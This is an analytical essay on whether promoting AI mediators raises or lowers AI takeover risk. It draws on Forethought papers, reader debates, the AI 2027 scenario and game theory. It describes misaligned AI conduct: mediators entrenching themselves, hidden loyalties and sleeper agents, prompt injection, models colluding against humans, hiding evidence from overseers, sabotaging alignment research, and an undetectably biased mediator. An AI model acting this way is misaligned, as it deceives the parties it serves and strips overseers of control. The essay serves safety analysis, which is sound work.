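# Does promoting AI mediation make an AI takeover more or less likely?

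## What an AI mediator is and how it could matter to a takeover

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps two or more parties reach an agreement they remain free to refuse. Such systems already exist. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group can endorse, and *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports experiments comparing AI mediators with human ones in disputes between buyers and sellers. Some researchers want to speed up the technology's development because better agreements could slow a race to build dangerous AI. But an AI system with aims of its own might use a mediator's privileged position to gain power it could not get otherwise.

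Suppose two AI companies would both like to slow down, but each suspects that the other would use a pause to catch up. Neither will show the other its training plans or safety results. Direct talks fail, so both share this information in confidence with an AI mediator. The mediator compares the plans and finds that each company would accept a six-month delay if the other stopped its largest training run. It proposes that trade, which either company can refuse, without telling either one what the other disclosed.

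The process is mediation because the two companies are free to refuse. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes a third party who helps others, with their consent, to develop mutually acceptable agreements, and it notes that parties may later withdraw that consent. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, similarly describes a process over which the parties keep control. An AI arbitrator's decision, by contrast, binds the parties. If the two companies had promised in advance to obey whatever pause the system chose, the system would be an arbitrator. A facilitator does less than a mediator, running the discussion but leaving the terms to the participants. An AI delegate negotiates for one party, so each company might send its own delegate to talks that a neutral mediator chairs.

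These roles overlap in practice. A facilitator becomes a mediator when it starts suggesting terms, and a mediator is close to being an arbitrator when nobody dares refuse its proposals.

### What the parties hand over

An AI mediator's power depends on what the parties entrust to it. They may let it see private information, set the agenda, draft the terms, help judge whether each side kept them, and carry out the terms itself. Some mediators will only see private information, while others will do all five.

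Much of the appeal of an AI mediator is that it could use private information. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests that AI could process relevant secrets without revealing them, and so find deals that open talks would miss. In the case of the two companies, the mediator would learn the training plans. It would probably also learn the worst terms each side would accept, which is perhaps the most useful information in a negotiation.

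Whoever controls the agenda decides whether the companies discuss inspections before or after they settle the length of the pause. According to the United Nations, human mediators usually have wide freedom over procedure, while their freedom to propose substance varies and can change during talks. AI mediators seem to propose substance freely. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, they suggested trade-offs significantly more often than the human mediators did. Where several deals would satisfy both sides, whoever writes the draft has a large say in which one they sign. Steering is a mediator's influence on what the parties agree to, as distinct from whether they agree at all. It can be unintended, since any first draft steers a little. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

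The remaining two powers apply after the signing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt imagine AI arms inspectors that states could trust not to leak what they saw, and say that sufficiently robust systems could even enforce some treaty provisions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) models enforcement on a small scale, in a simulated marketplace where AI agents may hand a trade to a mediator. If both traders hand it over, the mediator executes the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the mediator follows a rule the agents chose earlier by vote, and the other trader acts as it likes.

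This solves a problem, because many deals fail only because a party can't be sure the other side will do its part. But it greatly changes the mediator's position. Once both companies gave a mediator the power to shut off their data centres, they would no longer be free to refuse its proposals. The United Nations advises human mediators that others may be better placed to help carry out an agreement.

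### Openings, and three faults

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining power over human affairs that people cannot take back. The usual fear is of misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. The paper deliberately uses "knows" in a loose sense that includes a bias training has made instinctive.

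Mediation could affect this risk in two ways. Companies in a race have less time to find faults like that one, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that better coordination would let developers go slowly enough to be justifiably confident in what they build. But mediation could also create an opening, which is the chance that a misaligned system succeeds in taking over because of a role it has, when it would otherwise fail. A role as mediator wouldn't be decisive for a system that could take over from any position, or for one that would fail even with both companies' secrets and the switch to their data centres. The concern is with systems in between, and it's hard to say how wide that range is.

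Suppose the mediator gives the two companies a lopsided draft. There are at least three possible explanations, and people often confuse them.

An AI mediator may simply be bad at the job. *ProMediate* (2025), an evaluation framework, warns that AI interventions in an abusive conversation could unintentionally escalate tensions, and that demographic bias could lead a system to favour some participants. Shah and colleagues class such failures as mistakes, and they expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to reduce them drastically, because no adversary is trying to defeat the tests. An incompetent mediator contributes to a takeover mainly by letting the talks collapse and the race continue.

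A mediator may also be compromised, meaning that it serves a hidden human interest because someone trained, instructed or tricked it into doing so. If one of the two companies built the model, the other has reason to worry about this. This category is broader than what Shah and colleagues call misuse, where a user acts against the developer's wishes, because here the developer may be responsible. Any power that a compromised mediator gains goes to people, so the result could be a disaster but would not be an AI takeover.

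A misaligned mediator would slant the draft toward a goal that no human chose. It might name itself the permanent monitor of both companies and add a clause that makes it hard to replace. One question in the misalignment tests of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the model in a similar situation, facilitating communication between two rival AI research organisations.

Telling these faults apart matters because fixing one can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk that people will use it for catastrophic ends, although they think some approaches could in principle avoid this tradeoff. A mediator that reliably does what its owner wants is less likely to pursue its own goals, but it is also what an owner who meant to cheat would want. The faults can also combine.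 Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Any of these faults could also be a correlated failure, one that appears in many mediators at once because they run on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists correlated failures among the dangers of deploying many AI agents together. A biased model might skew thousands of disputes in the same direction in a single week, whereas a biased human mediator skews only the disputes he or she handles.

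### Cooperative AI and its own warnings

Much of the interest in AI mediation comes from a research programme called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper names four capabilities that cooperation tends to need: understanding other agents, communicating with them despite mistrust, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions, including shared norms and rules as well as formal bodies.

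The two AI companies mainly need a way to commit to pausing. Each would pause if it could be sure that the other would. Their problem is roughly a Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook game in which each player does better by cheating but both end up worse off if both cheat. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one player can resolve the dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. They list handing the decision to a trusted third party as one way to make commitments binding.

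The same paper was early to acknowledge that cooperative skill can do harm. Parties may cooperate at the expense of everyone outside the deal, as when firms collude on prices (and a joint pause between two AI companies could hide a similar arrangement). The skills used to cooperate can also be used to coerce. Understanding another party reveals its weak points, learning to send messages that others believe helps liars, and the ability to commit makes both threats and promises credible. Competition between groups may also be a good way to teach cooperation, in which case it would be hard to train cooperative skill without training competitive skill too.

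Dafoe and colleagues counter with the hypothesis that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out if everyone makes them, much as two chess players who train equally hard end up evenly matched. History, from single cells to states, also seems to have favoured larger cooperative structures over small parasitic ones.

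The second of these arguments fits mediation poorly. It depends on the skill being spread among parties who can check one another, and an AI mediator may concentrate it in a single system that understands both sides better than they understand it, leaving no party with comparable skill to check it. Hammond and colleagues don't address this problem in their later report, because they set aside risks that would arise in much the same way from a single AI system, including misalignment. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that trusted mediators may be especially useful for honest communication as opposed to deception, which seems right if the mediator deserves the trust.

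The programme's general answer to its own warnings is differential progress, which means speeding up technologies that lower a risk relative to those that raise it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity launched with a $15 million philanthropic commitment, therefore favours research on skills that raise welfare in many settings over research on skills that are just as useful for deception and manipulation. How far the two can be separated is unsettled, and the foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, lists the question as a topic for funding. *Cooperative AI*, an introduction for newcomers posted on an online forum, concedes that the skills are dangerous but argues that others are developing them anyway, so the field should study them and shift the balance towards benefit.

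### Promotion, and the alternatives to it

One way to promote AI mediation is to fund it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals for tools that improve negotiation and conflict resolution in areas such as armed conflict and climate change. The foundation's grants have been modest, ranging from £10,000 to £385,000 with a median near £150,000 as of its *Research Grants 2025* (2025). The foundation and three partners announced a larger fund of up to $10 million in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). That fund is for research on the safety of large populations of interacting AI agents, and its four priority areas do not include mediation between people.

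Developers can also promote AI mediation by training models to mediate, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would encourage by collecting specialised data and building benchmarks for negotiation tools. Companies can turn the models into products with good interfaces, strong privacy and a trusted name. Advocates can urge governments to adopt these products. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect such efforts to bring an important application forward by perhaps weeks or months where the commercial case is obvious, and possibly years where it isn't, but they doubt the gain could be decades. They think even small gains could matter if a tool that reduces a risk arrives before the capability that creates the risk.

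So promotion mostly changes when AI mediators arrive and how carefully people build them, and its effect on takeover risk is a comparison between two futures. A toy calculation helps. Let *m* be the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system that might attempt a takeover, *s* the chance that it succeeds without any special role, and *o* the size of the opening if it becomes a mediator. The risk is then

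*m* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *o*).

Promotion should lower *m*, through agreements that slow the race, and it raises *o* from zero. The following figures are invented to show how much depends on the alternative, and they assume that the misaligned system becomes the mediator.

Suppose the alternative to an AI mediator is no mediator, and that *m* is then 20% and *s* is 50%, for a risk of 10%. If AI mediators cut *m* to 16%, promoting them reduces the total risk as long as the opening is smaller than 25%.

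A human mediator is a tougher comparison. Suppose that good human mediators could bring *m* down to 17%. They create no opening for an AI system, so the risk would be 8.5%, and an AI mediator would lower it further only if its opening were below about 6%. The case for AI then depends on what it can do that people can't. Companies might let software read plans that they would never show to a person, because a person can't forget them afterwards. AI mediators may also be better at finding deals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* reports an advantage over human mediators in disputes with plenty of room for mutual gain.

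The third possibility is that AI mediators arrive even without promotion, but later and from less careful developers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect market forces to produce valuable applications not long after they become feasible. Suppose these later mediators cut *m* only to 18% and carry an opening of 40%. The risk is then 12.6%, and early, careful promotion is clearly less risky, even with an opening above one half. This is the most favourable comparison for promotion, but it also assumes that the careful mediators replace the careless ones. If the careful ones instead teach governments and companies to trust AI mediators in general, that trust may extend to the careless ones too.

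## The published arguments on both sides

The published case for promoting AI mediation rests mainly on two papers from Forethought. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, presents automated negotiation as a way for AI companies and governments to find alternatives to racing. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which they published with Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar in April 2026, describes particular tools in more detail, including AI mediators, arbitrators and monitors. The label "defense-favoured" indicates that they want to speed up only versions of these tools chosen with the possible harms in mind.

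The case against is more scattered. Much of it appears in readers' comments on the sketches and in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025.

### How mediation might slow a race

The argument for promotion is that mediators find deals that rivals would otherwise miss, the deals slow the race, and developers use the extra time to make their systems safer. The benefit depends on all three steps.

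Rivals can miss a good deal even when everyone acts in good faith. A company that admits it could accept a six-month pause reveals to its competitor how much it would concede. It can't easily make an offer that applies only if the competitor is secretly willing too. If the talks fail, each side still leaves knowing more about the other, so even trying to negotiate is risky. A mediator that hears both positions in confidence could ease all of these problems, particularly if it reports only whether a deal exists and deletes everything when none does.

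Forethought's design for automated negotiation combines AI delegates with a neutral mediator. Each party's delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about unclear preferences and chooses a bargaining strategy. A trusted third party runs the mediator, which talks privately with the delegates or the people they represent, looks for terms that everyone would view favorably and proposes them to the delegates. Each delegate then takes the proposal to its principal, with an analysis of how hard it would be to get better terms. For high stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure mediator whose code the parties can inspect. *AI Mediators* (2026), a position paper, also calls for work on mediators between AI agents and illustrates the idea with data from automated bargaining.

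An AI mediator would plausibly find deals that people miss. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that abundant AI labour could explore many possible agreements and examine what different coalitions would think of each. That should matter more for a pause among ten companies and three governments than for a pause between two companies.

But Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of pleasing the principal in the short term. Better engineering won't remove every obstacle either, since theorems about bargaining imply that parties will sometimes gain by misleading even a perfectly neutral mediator. One reader of the sketches worried that a delegate unable to lie would lose out to a human who could, so people would either avoid delegates or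 corrupt them. The reply was that an honest delegate can still withhold information, and that it could build a longer record of trustworthiness than any individual person. This seems right for a delegate that handles thousands of small contracts, but it's less reassuring for a treaty that the parties negotiate once.

A deal also has to slow the race, so the parties must want it and keep to it. A mediator can only find terms that both sides would accept. In one ending of *AI 2027*, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and the leaders of the top American company ask the President why he would stop when they are winning. The two sides understand each other quite well. A mediator might still have found terms that the Americans preferred to winning. Otherwise, it would have had to change what they wanted, which is closer to persuasion than mediation.

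Forethought proposes confidential monitoring to help parties keep their deals. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reviews all of one organisation's data and requests anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both organisations what it concluded, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to distort the result. The operator then deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

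A reader objected that generative AI makes plausible evidence easy to fabricate, so the auditor could lend credibility to fakes. One of the sketches' authors agreed that this makes monitoring the hardest of the proposed tools. He or she suggested that the auditor might need to explore for itself, perhaps with robots and cameras, because a whole fake environment is much harder to keep consistent than a fake file. The reader answered that many disputes are about whether an action counts as compliance, which cameras can't settle. The author accepted that this is hard to observe, but said the main purpose was to let people make agreements about more things.

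For an AI pause, this defence works better for counting running chips than for deciding whether a training run counts as safety research. It also adds a risk, because an auditor with robots, cameras and free access to a company's data is harder to fool but much better placed to do harm if it is misaligned.

Even a real slowdown helps only if developers use it well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that automating alignment research could make a problem that is functionally impossible to solve in time solvable with enough computing power. A short delay could therefore be valuable if it falls after that automation arrives and before AI systems become dangerous. But a treaty that caps the largest training runs doesn't oblige anyone to do safety work in the meantime. The AI systems doing the research may also undermine it. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned model holds back on the small share of alignment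 research that might expose it.

The toy calculation assumed that AI mediators would cut the chance of a misaligned system from 20% to 16%. Suppose that a slowdown which leads to serious safety work would halve the chance from 20% to 10%. The whole chain must then hold with a probability of 40% for the average to be 16%. If its three links are equally likely to hold, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 74%. That is high, though not absurd, for links that nobody has tested on a dispute of this size.

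Forethought nevertheless suggests that the benefits of better coordination might be "close to necessary" for a safe transition to more powerful AI. People can also coordinate through human mediators, so the argument for AI mediators also depends on human mediators being too slow or too few. The sketches offer some support for this, since they anticipate many high-stakes governance decisions in a short period if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

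*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers whether aligned AI systems could defend people against hostile ones, which might reduce the need for global coordination on difficult measures such as pauses. If that worked, mediation would matter less. But this defense requires somebody to have already built a powerful aligned system, and a slowdown is supposed to provide the time to build one.

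### Responding together to a misaligned system

Coordination could also help after somebody has built a misaligned system. Forethought suggests that the rest of society could use coordination tools against colluding companies or people plotting a coup, and the same reasoning applies to misaligned AI. Suppose a company finds signs that its newest model is sabotaging the company's work but stays quiet for fear of losing customers, and two competitors hide similar signs for the same reason. A mediator could tell all three that they share a problem and help them agree to withdraw their models at the same time.

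This argument doesn't depend on slowing the race. In the toy formula, a coordinated response lowers *s*, the chance that a misaligned system succeeds without any special role. If *m* stays at 20% and *s* falls from 50% to 40%, promotion reduces the total risk as long as the opening is smaller than about 17%.

The difficulty is that the mediator has to be trustworthy when people have stopped trusting AI systems. If it runs on the suspect model, the companies are relying on that model to organise its own removal. *AI 2027* describes a similar problem, in which the misaligned model Agent-5 ensures that the oversight committee never gets the evidence that would make it call a halt. So the argument is fairly good if the mediator is independent of the systems under suspicion, but poor otherwise.

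### "It will be built anyway"

In its sketches, Forethought responds to the dangers partly by arguing that the technology is so useful that someone will almost inevitably develop it at some point. On this view, abstaining only leaves the work to less careful people, while those who get involved early can influence which versions are built, how seriously the builders take the downsides, and how soon the public gets access.

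There is some evidence that AI systems are gaining the basic skills needed for mediation. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research agency ARIA, a researcher calls negotiation between AI agents "surprisingly feasible". The researcher says that within a few years, language models went from barely keeping track of a conversation to negotiating, implementing and enforcing agreements from end to end.

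The argument that AI mediators would be built anyway is weakest for the ones that matter most to takeover risk. Forethought sees clear commercial incentives for faster facilitation, negotiation and arbitration, but it expects diplomacy to adopt the tools more slowly than business and thinks confidential monitoring may need philanthropic or government money. A pause between nuclear powers would need both diplomatic tools and confidential monitoring. So promoters can't easily claim credit for making treaty mediators possible and also say that those mediators would have existed anyway. They can say that the mediators would have come later and in a worse form, but that claim depends on how much later and how much worse, and nobody has those numbers.

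Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also argue that promotion is more practical than delay, because one group can often speed up a helpful application by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. But a group that can act alone can also promote a dangerous application by mistake. If ten groups consider promoting confidential mediators and nine correctly judge them too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead.

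The sketches do name some versions with little potential for misuse. One is transparent facilitation, where participants can see what the system is doing. Another is widely available "charter tech", software that predicts how an organisation's rules will work in practice and where somebody might exploit them. Neither needs access to rivals' secrets, which makes them safer but less useful to two AI companies that won't show each other their training plans. Forethought expects that accelerating some versions of coordination technology is beneficial on balance, but it calls the question open and asks for more analysis of which versions, if any, are robustly good.

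### A lever inside the infrastructure

The sketches mainly discuss abuse by people. One reader pointed this out and argued that if AI systems negotiate on people's behalf, arbitrate disputes, monitor agreements and profile preferences, a misaligned or manipulated layer in that infrastructure could be a powerful means of influence or control.

This argument also depends on a causal chain, in which people give the system access, and it conceals its aims, uses what it learns to shape their agreements, and turns that influence into power they can't take back. The last step is the hardest, because a mediator might skew a hundred contracts and still lose its influence when its users switch it off. That step becomes easier if some of the agreements give AI systems lasting control over computing power or weapons, or make the mediator difficult to replace. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the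 related danger that commitment tools could lead humanity to lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

According to the reply to the reader, the concern was significant, but manipulation of the system by outsiders was a more immediate one. The reasoning was that many of the applications could work with models not much stronger than today's, while effective scheming would require a significant step up in capabilities. Scheming here means that a system hides its aims while working towards them. Weaker forms of misalignment would look much like ordinary unreliability. If this is right, some AI systems will be good enough to mediate but too weak to scheme effectively, and people can promote mediation with them at little risk of a takeover.

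One critic responded that coordination tools were supposed to become more valuable, perhaps critical, as AI progress accelerates, and that by then the strongest models will give much better grounds for worrying about scheming. The critic asked whether people would really keep using a model like Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for coordination once the frontier had reached Opus 6 or 8. The respondent thought this was plausible. People could, for example, run old, cheap models in parallel with the main system and investigate wherever their outputs differed. But the respondent added that if there are big misalignment problems and nobody is seriously tracking the possibility, "that's gonna be a problem".

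Much of the disagreement is about whether an old model can still mediate when everyone else has new ones. One reason to think it can is that the parties have to choose a mediator jointly. A company can upgrade its own delegate whenever it likes, but either side can refuse a new mediator, so a cautious party could hold out for the old one.

On the other hand, an old mediator may not understand what the stronger delegates are doing. *AI 2027* describes a similar problem with monitoring. An old model called Agent-2 does most of the monitoring of Agent-5, because it's hard to justify paying more for the models in between, and it is hopelessly outclassed. Forethought also doubts that current systems have good enough judgement for high-stakes arbitration. A treaty probably requires judgement at least as good, so the safe range may not include the deals that matter most. The upper end of that range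 is also uncertain, and the year's incidents involving AI agents give some reason to think it is lower than the reply supposed.

### Manipulated mediators and hidden loyalties

Outsiders can attack a mediator without tampering with its training. Forethought mentions prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI system in material it will read. One of the two AI companies could submit a long technical plan that contains a hidden instruction to favour a shorter inspection period. Hammond and colleagues, in a passage that the online catalogue PromptRiskDB reproduces, warn that an attack on somebody's AI delegate could extract private information about that person. An attack on a mediator could expose private information about every party.

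Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a subtler option for the developer. The head of an AI company could replace employees with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make future models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the models they help build, until secretly loyal systems were running inside the military. The report cites existing demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, as proof that the basic idea is possible. According to the report, systems would probably be tested carefully before any military deployment, but secret loyalties could still be very difficult to detect.

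A model with a hidden loyalty would be well suited to secretly favoring one side as a mediator. Secure hardware could let both companies verify that the mediator was running the model they had approved, with the instructions they had read, but not that its training had left it neutral. A developer who wants influence over a treaty would only need the mediator to give one side slightly better terms, which is less conspicuous than staging a coup.

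A misaligned system could use the same mechanism. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, much as the company head in *AI-Enabled Coups* plants loyalty to himself in AI systems. To guard against either, somebody has to verify what a model is ultimately trying to do, and passing a test of good behaviour doesn't establish that.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that the main gain from these tools is credible neutrality at large scale, because many kinds of deals become viable once the parties trust the intermediary. The same reader thought the strategic question was who controls the coordination layer. These two points are in tension, because secretly controlling a neutral intermediary becomes more valuable as more deals depend on it.

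### Many mediators and many agents

Another reader broadly favoured the technology but worried about correlated failures if every version relied on the same class of models. Negotiation systems built on Anthropic's model Claude, for example, would by default share Claude's difficulty with some types of conflict and any bias towards particular positions. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the sketches, raised a similar concern in a different discussion, about whether a country might run much of its economy on copies of a single AI system. She expected this to increase the risk of correlated failures and vulnerabilities.

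A shared bias is not a takeover by itself, and people might notice the pattern and correct it in every mediator with one update. The danger is greater if the shared fault is misalignment. Copies of a misaligned model would have similar goals, so a thousand mediators could, without communicating, all favour clauses that expand AI systems' authority. Using models from different developers would help, but less so if the developers train on similar data with similar methods.

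In the discussion of the sketches, a commenter also worried that an economy full of AI delegates and mediators would have many more channels through which AI systems could work together against the people using them. The commenter was particularly worried about smart misaligned systems coordinating with relatively stupid, obedient ones, and compared the risk to digital banking, which probably gave computer hackers more to exploit than traditional banking did. The commenter thought that AI systems might find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans, but said that more channels could leave society more vulnerable even if they didn't.

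Old mediators may not be safe, because a mediator too weak to scheme may also be too weak to notice that a stronger delegate is using it. If both companies' delegates run on misaligned models that want fewer inspections, they could give the mediator false accounts of their principals' preferences, and it would faithfully propose the treaty the delegates wanted. The commenter saw an advantage in simple systems, comparing them to the primitive computers one would rather have controlling nuclear weapons. But a computer that follows a fixed procedure is protected largely because it accepts so little input, while a mediator has to accept almost any input to be useful.

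### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027, OpenBrain researchers find signs that the company's AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has an ending for each decision.

In the race ending, the committee carries on and OpenBrain gets Agent-5. By 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its position. The two models have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race follows.

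In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the two governments agree to stop. As the central term of the deal, the AI systems propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same with its own system. But Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two misaligned models. It inherits the goals of both, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

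The story's account of verification is coherent. The monitors could watch chips being replaced, but they couldn't observe the new system's goals. Each country relied on its own AI to check the other's, and the two AIs were already cooperating.

The treaty in "AI 2027" is a weaker example of mediation giving AIs an opening to take over. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 act as delegates, and there is no neutral mediator. More importantly, the treaty comes after December 2027, which according to the scenario was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. By 2029, the treaty mostly saves the two AI systems from fighting each other. A fight might have given people another chance, but the scenario doesn't cover that possibility.

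A better example comes earlier in the same ending, in December 2027, when Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. Copies that handle secrets have hidden ways to pass important ones to the rest. Agent-5 also trades favours, telling one official that a senator is interested in a proposal and might go along with the official's agenda if the two worked together. It is doing a mediator's work among people who confide in it, though nobody has appointed it as a mediator. It thinks an open coup could fail because humans might still shut it down, so it gains power through their institutions instead. This is an opening in the full sense, but Agent-5 also handles defence research and helps run the company, and it's hard to say how much the go-between role adds to these.

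The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so they can no longer coordinate easily, and its researchers uncover the model's lies. According to the introduction to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. According to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, a series of more transparent models and an international treaty in 2028 follow, and humans keep control.

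Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty, so the more important difference is that in the slowdown ending, people find and remove the misaligned system before they sign it. The argument for promoting mediation reverses this order, with an early deal that gives people the time needed to make AI safe. Both orders could work if weak and reasonably trustworthy models helped broker the early deal. But the first slowdown in *AI 2027* comes from public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment, not from a deal.

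A scenario like this can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the last without anyone behaving absurdly. That answers anyone who thinks AI-negotiated treaties couldn't possibly go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely the path is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to happen exactly as told. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing the strategy of AI systems to predicting a much better chess player's moves, and say they aren't particularly attached to this scenario. The hopeful story in which mediation leads to safety is also coherent, and the same limit applies to it.

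Small changes to the assumptions can produce quite different endings. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. One reader discussing the scenario online describes a treaty, enforced by the AI system Consensus-1, that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and the Chinese model to 50%, and leaves the rest for human institutions to distribute. People would get a share under this bargain among AI systems, but they would depend on an AI system to enforce it.

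Kokotajlo's team still favors international agreements about AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview about the team's more recent scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, say it describes what the team thinks should happen instead. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team recommends an international deal between all major powers, and Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work. Companies that disclosed that much would have few secrets left for a confidential mediator to keep, though two rivals who refused to disclose it would still have a use for one.

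## What game theory says about a mediator's power

Many warnings about AI mediators assume that people will trust them too much. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, allows a stricter test because its players follow advice only when doing so serves their own interests. A mediator still has considerable power over these players.

### Advice worth following

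Suppose each of the two AI companies must decide whether to start a very large training run. If both start one, an accident or a government crackdown ruins them and each gets 0. If only one starts, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 6. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, and they call starting the run "dare" and holding back "yield".

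| | B dares | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets 2 |
| **A yields** | A gets 2, B gets 7 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

In Chicken, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that expects its rival to dare would rather yield. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so neither would follow advice to cooperate, and a mediator could help only by enforcing the deal. Which game the companies are playing depends on how bad they think an all-out race would be.

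Without a mediator, one company might always dare while the other always yields. If neither is willing to always yield, each can dare with a probability of 1/3. The expected payoff from daring is then 2/3 × 7, or about 4.67, the same as the expected payoff from yielding, 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own behaviour, but it leads both companies to dare one time in nine.

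A fair mediator can improve on this. It picks one of three plans with equal probability: A dares and B yields, B dares and A yields, or both yield. It privately tells each company only its own part. The companies never collide, and each gets 5 on average.

Neither company has a reason to disobey. If the mediator tells A to dare, A knows that B will yield, so daring gives A 7 and yielding only 6. If the mediator tells A to yield, B is equally likely to dare or yield, so yielding gives A 4 on average and daring 3.5. The scheme works only because the mediator doesn't tell A what it told B. If A learned that B was also going to yield, A would dare.

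The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974, and it is now called a correlated equilibrium. Let *μ*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the mediator recommends action *a* to A and *b* to B, and let *u* be A's payoff. For every action *a* that the mediator might recommend, and every alternative *a*′, A must satisfy

Σ *μ*(*a*, *b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *μ*(*a*, *b*) × *u*(*a*′, *b*),

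where the sums run over B's possible actions. The same must hold for B. In words, each player does at least as well by obeying as by doing anything else, given what the advice reveals about the other player.

In a later paper, Aumann noted that the usual argument for Nash equilibrium can sound circular, since each player does its part only because it expects the other to do the same. The argument makes sense if the players have a specific reason to know each other's strategies, and a trusted mediator can give them one.

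Real parties also have secrets to report. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, studies communication equilibrium, in which no player expects to gain by manipulating either its reports or its actions. Suppose A privately knows *t* and B privately knows *r*, and the mediator's recommendations depend on what they report. For every true *t*, every false report *t*′ and every plan *d* for responding to the advice, A must satisfy

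Σ *p*(*r* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *b* | *t*, *r*) *u*(*a*, *b*, *t*, *r*) ≥ Σ *p*(*r* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *b* | *t*′, *r*) *u*(*d*(*a*), *b*, *t*, *r*).

Here *p*(*r* | *t*) is A's belief about B's secret, and the sums run over *r*, *a* and *b*. The condition rules out lying, disobeying, and lying in order to disobey more profitably.

An honest mediator of this kind is as useful as any communication system could be. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* explains that communication equilibria are the limit of what players can achieve by communicating, and that a mediator can reach any of them by taking honest reports and giving advice that the players obey. This is a strong theoretical argument for mediators, but it depends on the mediator applying the rule everyone thinks it is applying.

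### A tilt that both sides obey

Now suppose the mediator secretly favours A. Half the time it has A dare and B yield, one-sixth of the time it has A yield and B dare, and one-third of the time it has both yield. A's average payoff rises to 5.83 and B's falls to 4.17. The total is still 10, so anyone who judged the mediator by the joint gains would not notice the bias.

Both companies still do best to obey. When the mediator tells B to yield, there is a 60% chance that A is daring, so B's expected payoff is 3.6 from yielding and 2.8 from daring. When it tells A to yield, both choices have the same expected payoff, about 4.67, so A can't gain by disobeying. The mediator could not shift the odds any further without changing how often both companies yield.

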